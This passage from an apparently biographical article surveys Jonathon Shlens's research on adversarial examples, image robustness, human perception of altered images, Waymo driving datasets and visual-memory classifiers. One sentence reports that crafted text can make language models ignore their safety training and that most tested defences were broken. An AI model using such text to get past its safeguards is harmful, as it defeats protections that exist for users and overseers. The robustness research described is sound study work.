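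To test this, the team gave two simpler models examples made to fool a maxout network. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. When FGSM fooled RBF networks, their average confidence was only 1.2%, but these networks generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every mistake.

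Stronger attacks showed the limits of both the linearity explanation and training on FGSM examples as a defence. If a network were linear around an image, a single FGSM step would be the worst possible change. But in 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and caused far more errors. CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but got essentially every image wrong under the multi-step attack. Networks trained on multi-step examples got at best about 46% right under the same attack.

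One cause is gradient masking, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists as a weakness of FGSM training. The network's gradients become misleading at the training images, so a one-step attack changes the image in a poor direction, even though other small changes would still fool the network. The drop to 17.9% therefore shows resistance to one weak attack and is little evidence of robustness in general.

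Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019, arguing that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but are fragile and mean nothing to people. In one experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 image so that a network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting training set is full of wrong labels. A new network trained only on this set still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the altered patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

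This is strong evidence that adversarial examples aren't just an effect of arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out the linear account. Near-linear behaviour can still explain how small changes add up, even if fragile patterns are the reason separate networks are sensitive to the same changes.

Robustness has improved slowly since then. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against strong attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy on clean images was close to 100% by then. Carefully chosen text can similarly get language models to ignore their safety training. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. There still seems to be no general fix in 2026.

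### Noise, fog and video

Shlens returned to the subject in 2019 as third of five authors on *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019). He and his colleagues looked mainly at images that nobody had altered to fool a model, and asked why training that improves performance on some kinds of image damage worsens it on others.

Yin and colleagues separated images into fine detail (high frequencies) and broad patches of light and colour (low frequencies). Networks could correctly classify over 50% of ImageNet pictures from fine detail that people could barely see. They thought this was probably related to the fragile patterns Ilyas described.

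They then compared four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. AutoAugment, in the last row, applies a varied mix of image transformations that an algorithm selected.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise (random speckle) | Fog | Contrast change | Average over 15 kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| With random noise | 94% | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
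| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by nine points on clean images and 17 in fog. Yin and colleagues argue that both noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. But this explanation is incomplete, because when the team trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

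The paper also helps to explain why some defences fail. Developers had tried compressing images to remove fine detail, where they thought adversarial changes were hidden. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network is sensitive to changes at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use changes that survive compression.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, tested image models on neighbouring video frames instead of artificially damaged images. Shlens is the last of the five authors, and his website lists the paper under a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The team took 56,209 frames from YouTube videos, along with the five frames before and after each one, at 15 frames a second. They measured how often a model that classified a frame correctly also classified its neighbours correctly.

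They tested 12 network designs, including Inception v3, and found that more accurate models were generally more robust. None of the training techniques they tried, including a form of adversarial training, helped every design. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs that caused a model to make an error were close enough to count as adversarial examples under the usual limit of 16 levels per pixel. The limit applies to the most-changed pixel, so a single moving edge can exceed it, which makes the figure less dramatic than it sounds. Still, it shows that resistance to tiny adversarial changes is a poor measure of how well a model will perform under ordinary motion.

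The size of the video problem is less certain. The best models lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, and *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) points out that nobody had checked whether the object was still clearly visible in those frames. The paper reports a more thorough test and concludes that natural changes between frames are a significant challenge.

Shlens's publication list has several related papers in less prominent positions. They cover learned training algorithms that make models robust to noise (2019), whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy (2021 and 2022), and robustness in models that combine several kinds of input (2023).

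### Do adversarial changes affect people?

The 2014 paper assumed that adversarial images do not fool people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that such images slightly affect people too, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, published in *Nature Communications*. Shlens was the eighth of eleven authors.

Its first experiment came from earlier work by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), which did not involve Shlens. The researchers showed 38 people images altered with an added pattern, for about 63 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) than on control images, which had the same pattern added upside down. But the changes were large, up to 32 levels per pixel, and may simply have hidden useful parts of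 the picture.

Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, used changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose which looked more like a given class. In the most convincing setup, the team altered one copy of, say, an omelette picture so that networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. They asked some participants which copy was more cat-like and, in alternating blocks, which was more truck-like. Since the pair was the same for both questions, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy couldn't explain the result.

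| Comparison | People tested | Choices above the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More cat-like against less cat-like copy of a cat | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Altered copy against one with the pattern flipped | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Copies altered towards two different classes | 389 | 5–7 points |

Cats are one example of the several classes used. Even at 2 levels per pixel, the bias was small but reliable, at about 0.2 standard deviations. At that strength in the two-class experiment, people chose the copy that matched the alteration 52% of the time. A network that the team had not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the study's authors, said participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

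In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers had reported in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. However, they studied more obvious alterations than Veerabadran and colleagues, who designed their controls with such objections in mind. The newer result seems solid as a small average effect across many choices, but it does not show that people will mistake one object for another.

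Veerabadran and colleagues raised the safety concern that somebody could automatically alter images to nudge judgements across a large population. They also asked whether such changes could make a face look more trustworthy, but had not tested this. This is a joint statement by eleven people, so it can't be credited to Shlens alone.

### His public views

Shlens has no known interview, talk or statement of his own on AI risk, alignment or governance. He is not among the 867 named signatories of the July 2026 open letter on slowing AI development, in the copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Another 267 people signed anonymously, and the absence of his name is not evidence of his views.

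## How did he come to Google DeepMind, and what does he do there?

In his last years at Google Brain, Shlens often worked with Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. His publication list has nine papers from 2019 to 2022 on lidar or the movements of road users, and he is last author of three. He then went to Apple, and he seems to have been there when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

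### The Waymo Open Dataset

A driverless car needs to know how far away things are, which is hard to work out from a photograph. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues released a large collection of lidar and camera recordings for outside researchers. Shlens is 23rd of the 25 authors. He and five others were from Google, and the remaining 19 worked at Waymo.

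Each car carried five lidars and five cameras. The data from the roof lidar reach 75 metres, and the data from the other four reach 20 metres. For each reflection, the dataset gives the distance, the strength and how much the pulse had stretched. A weak, stretched reflection usually comes from dust, fog or rain. The lidar and camera timings almost always agree to within 8 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres a second moves 12 centimetres in that time, so software can match laser points to pixels fairly precisely.

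Trained staff then drew a box around every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign in the lidar data. Each box consists of seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. An object keeps the same identity number throughout a scene, so researchers can also test whether a system tracks it. The staff labelled the camera images separately, with flat boxes.

The dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, with ten lidar frames a second. That is only 6.4 hours of driving, but it contains about 230,000 frames and 12 million three-dimensional boxes. It covers 76 square kilometres, counting everything within 75 metres of the cars' routes, which is about 15 times the area covered by the largest comparable dataset of the time. The lidar labels include 60,000 different vehicles but only 620 cyclists.

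### Does a detector work in another city?

Waymo recorded the scenes in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Sun and colleagues treated the last two as one suburban area and trained the same lidar detector separately on scenes from San Francisco, from the suburbs and from both. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 on finding objects, avoiding false alarms and getting the objects' direction right. A vehicle counts as found only if the overlap between its predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the space they fill together.

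| Trained on | Vehicles in San Francisco | Vehicles in suburbs | Pedestrians in San Francisco | Pedestrians in suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

In each area, the vehicle detector trained on the other area's data scored about seven points lower than the local one. (The paper's text gives drops of 8.0 and 7.6 points, which don't match its table.) The San Francisco detector did worse in the suburbs despite training on more labeled vehicles than the suburban one (2.9 million boxes against 1.9 million), so the cause must be differences between the two areas rather than a shortage of examples.

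The pedestrian results are harder to interpret because the training data included about 2 million pedestrian boxes from San Francisco and only 210,000 from the suburbs. The suburban detector's 18-point deficit in San Francisco may come mostly from being trained on too few pedestrians.

### Predicting several road users together

A driverless car also has to anticipate where other road users will go. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (2021), on which Shlens is 17th of 18 authors, has 104,000 segments of 20 seconds from 1,750 kilometres of road. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021), on which he is the last of 14 authors, used it to train a model that predicts several paths at once. If two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, a model that treats them separately may predict that both will go first. Scene Transformer instead produces several futures for the whole scene, each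 with a probability. During training, the program compares every future with what the road users did and corrects only the closest one, so the others can cover different outcomes. For pairs of vehicles, the best of six futures was off by 1.76 metres on average over eight seconds, compared with 2.08 metres when the model was trained to predict each vehicle separately. The model still missed at least one of the two paths about half the time. A planner can also give the model the car's intended destination and see how the predicted traffic adapts.

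Researchers still cite both datasets. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset about rare driving situations, cites them along with two newer Waymo datasets. One of the newer datasets is for testing systems that handle the whole driving task, and the other contains questions about safety-critical scenes. Neither is in Shlens's publication list. Training has also grown in scale. *STELLAR* (2026) describes detection models with up to 500 million parameters, trained on over 50 million driving examples, roughly 200 times the number of lidar frames in the 2019 dataset.

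### His time at Apple

Author lists give rough dates for Shlens's time at Apple. *Scene Transformer*, from June 2021, lists him on Google's Brain Team. By October 2022, his email address on *Perceptual Grouping in Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) was an Apple one. That paper came out of an internship, so he had probably been at Apple for at least a few months. *STAIR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also list him at Apple, in January and April 2023. The April paper marks another author as having left the company, but not Shlens. In June, *MOFI* (Wu, Timofeev and colleagues, 2023) included the note "Work done while at Apple" with his name.

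He therefore probably left Apple between April and June 2023. Google announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind that April, so Google DeepMind most likely already existed, or was about to, when he returned to Google. It is unknown whether he joined the new unit straight away. *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2024*, Apple's programme of its events at the conference that May, lists him as "Google (contributions while at Apple)". A paper from August 2024 gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

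### Teaching a model where things are

Shlens is last author on only one of the four papers, the perceptual grouping paper. Its first author, Kanchana Ranasinghe, was an intern he advised with Alexander Toshev, a research manager at Apple.

The paper deals with a weakness of CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. CLIP can usually tell that a photograph contains a bird but is very bad at locating it. When the researchers asked for a label at each position in a bird photograph, they got "bird" everywhere, including the background.

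Part of the trouble is how such models condense a picture. The network computes a list of features for each small patch, then combines them into one list and compares it with the caption. CLIP combines them with an extra unit that gathers information from all the patches, and some similar models take an average. Ranasinghe and colleagues kept only the largest value of each feature. Suppose one feature has values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 in four patches. The average is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.8. Training adjusts all four values if the model uses the average, but only the 0.8 if it uses the maximum. The team suspected that the method worked because of this focus on one place, but they didn't prove it.

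They also started from image and text networks already trained on other data. After training on 12 million captioned images, the full model scored 50.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true outlines on a standard test of marking out objects. The score fell to 11.6 with averaging and to 23.5 without the earlier training. The full model's accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower, at 42.3% compared with 44.0% for averaging.

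The model, CLIPpy, also relied less on backgrounds than ordinary CLIP. On Waterbirds, an artificial test with two kinds of bird shown against land or water, CLIP recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but only 48.1% on land. CLIPpy recognised 76.9% on water and 74.9% on land. On ADE20K, a dataset of cluttered scenes with 150 labels, a version of CLIPpy trained on 134 million images scored only 13.5 for marking out objects, compared with 5.1 for CLIP trained on the same images.

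The other Apple papers are also about how models represent what they take in:

- STAIR describes a picture with weighted words and word fragments, which a person can read. Given a caption, it ranked the right picture first 41.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for a CLIP model with the same training data. Shlens is eighth of ten authors.
- MOFI learns from 1.1 billion web images that software had labelled with about 2 million named things. Shlens is eighth of eleven authors.
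- The robustness paper tests models that learn from some combination of video, sound and text and then have to work with a different one. Shlens is fifth of six authors.

### A visual memory

According to his website, Shlens was still a principal scientist and research director in January 2026, leading organisations that work on machine learning, computer vision and basic science. One of his 2024 papers is *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, but he is 49th of 67 authors, so his own part in it is hard to judge. He is last author on both papers he lists for 2025.

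One of them is *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024), which appeared the following year at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Its eight authors all worked at Google DeepMind. An ordinary classifier stores its knowledge across millions of weights, which makes it hard to add or remove a single fact. The team kept the knowledge in a database instead.

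They began with DinoV2, an image network that Meta had trained without labels, and left its weights alone. They ran every ImageNet training image through it and stored the resulting list of features with the image's label. To classify a new picture, the system computes its features, finds the stored entries that are most similar, and lets them vote. An entry's vote has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{2+r}$$

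where $r$ is its rank, counting the nearest as 0. Suppose the five nearest entries are, in order, wolf, wolf, husky, husky and husky. A simple count would choose husky. With these weights, wolf gets $0.50+0.33=0.83$ and husky gets $0.25+0.20+0.17=0.62$, so the answer is wolf. Older voting methods gave distant entries too much weight, and their accuracy fell as more entries took part. With rank voting, accuracy rose and then levelled off. At its best, though, it only tied with the leading older method on this network, at 83.6% on ImageNet.

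The researchers added 64 classes that ImageNet lacks by storing images of them, without any training. The system recognised new pictures from these classes 87.4% of the time, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 83.6%. With only one stored image for each ImageNet class, its accuracy was still about 59%.

Once an entry is deleted, it can't affect a decision. But Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the information completely only if the underlying network never trained on the image. They suggest training the network on public data and keeping private data in the memory. A user can also see which entries led to a decision. The team used this to find stored images that often contributed to mistakes, and reducing their weight raised accuracy to 84.1%.

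This flexibility comes with lower accuracy than a conventional classifier trained on the same DinoV2 features, which reached 86.3% on ImageNet. The gap was much wider on a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where the classifier scored 71.3% against 58.8%. The best ImageNet result, 88.5%, came from giving the 50 nearest entries and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both images and text. Gemini scored 69.6% when given only the picture. The version that uses Gemini is less simple, since a large model makes the final choice.

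The other 2025 paper, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, appeared at CVPR and has nine authors. Visual composition is how the things in a picture relate to each other, such as whether a dog is chasing a cat or being chased by it.

### Retina research and former interns

Shlens continued to do some research on the retina. In 2018 he was the last of five authors on *Learning a Neural Response Metric for Retinal Prosthesis*, which deals with devices that stimulate retinal cells electrically to restore some sight. He is also the ninth of ten authors on *Individual variability of neural computations in the primate retina*, a paper in *Neuron* that his website lists under 2021. Nishal Shah, one of Shlens's former interns, is first author of both papers, and E.J. Chichilnisky, Shlens's long-standing collaborator, is a co-author of both.

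His website names 20 former interns and residents. The best known is probably Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, though the publication list includes no paper they wrote together. Tianqi Chen, now at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Net2Net* (2016) with Ian Goodfellow and Shlens. The paper is about transferring what one network has learned to a larger one. Simon Kornblith, first author of the study on ImageNet transfer, went on to Anthropic. Benjamin Caine worked on both Waymo datasets and Scene Transformer, and the website lists him at Google DeepMind. Some of the website's listings are out of date. For example, it still places Karpathy at OpenAI, which he left in 2024.
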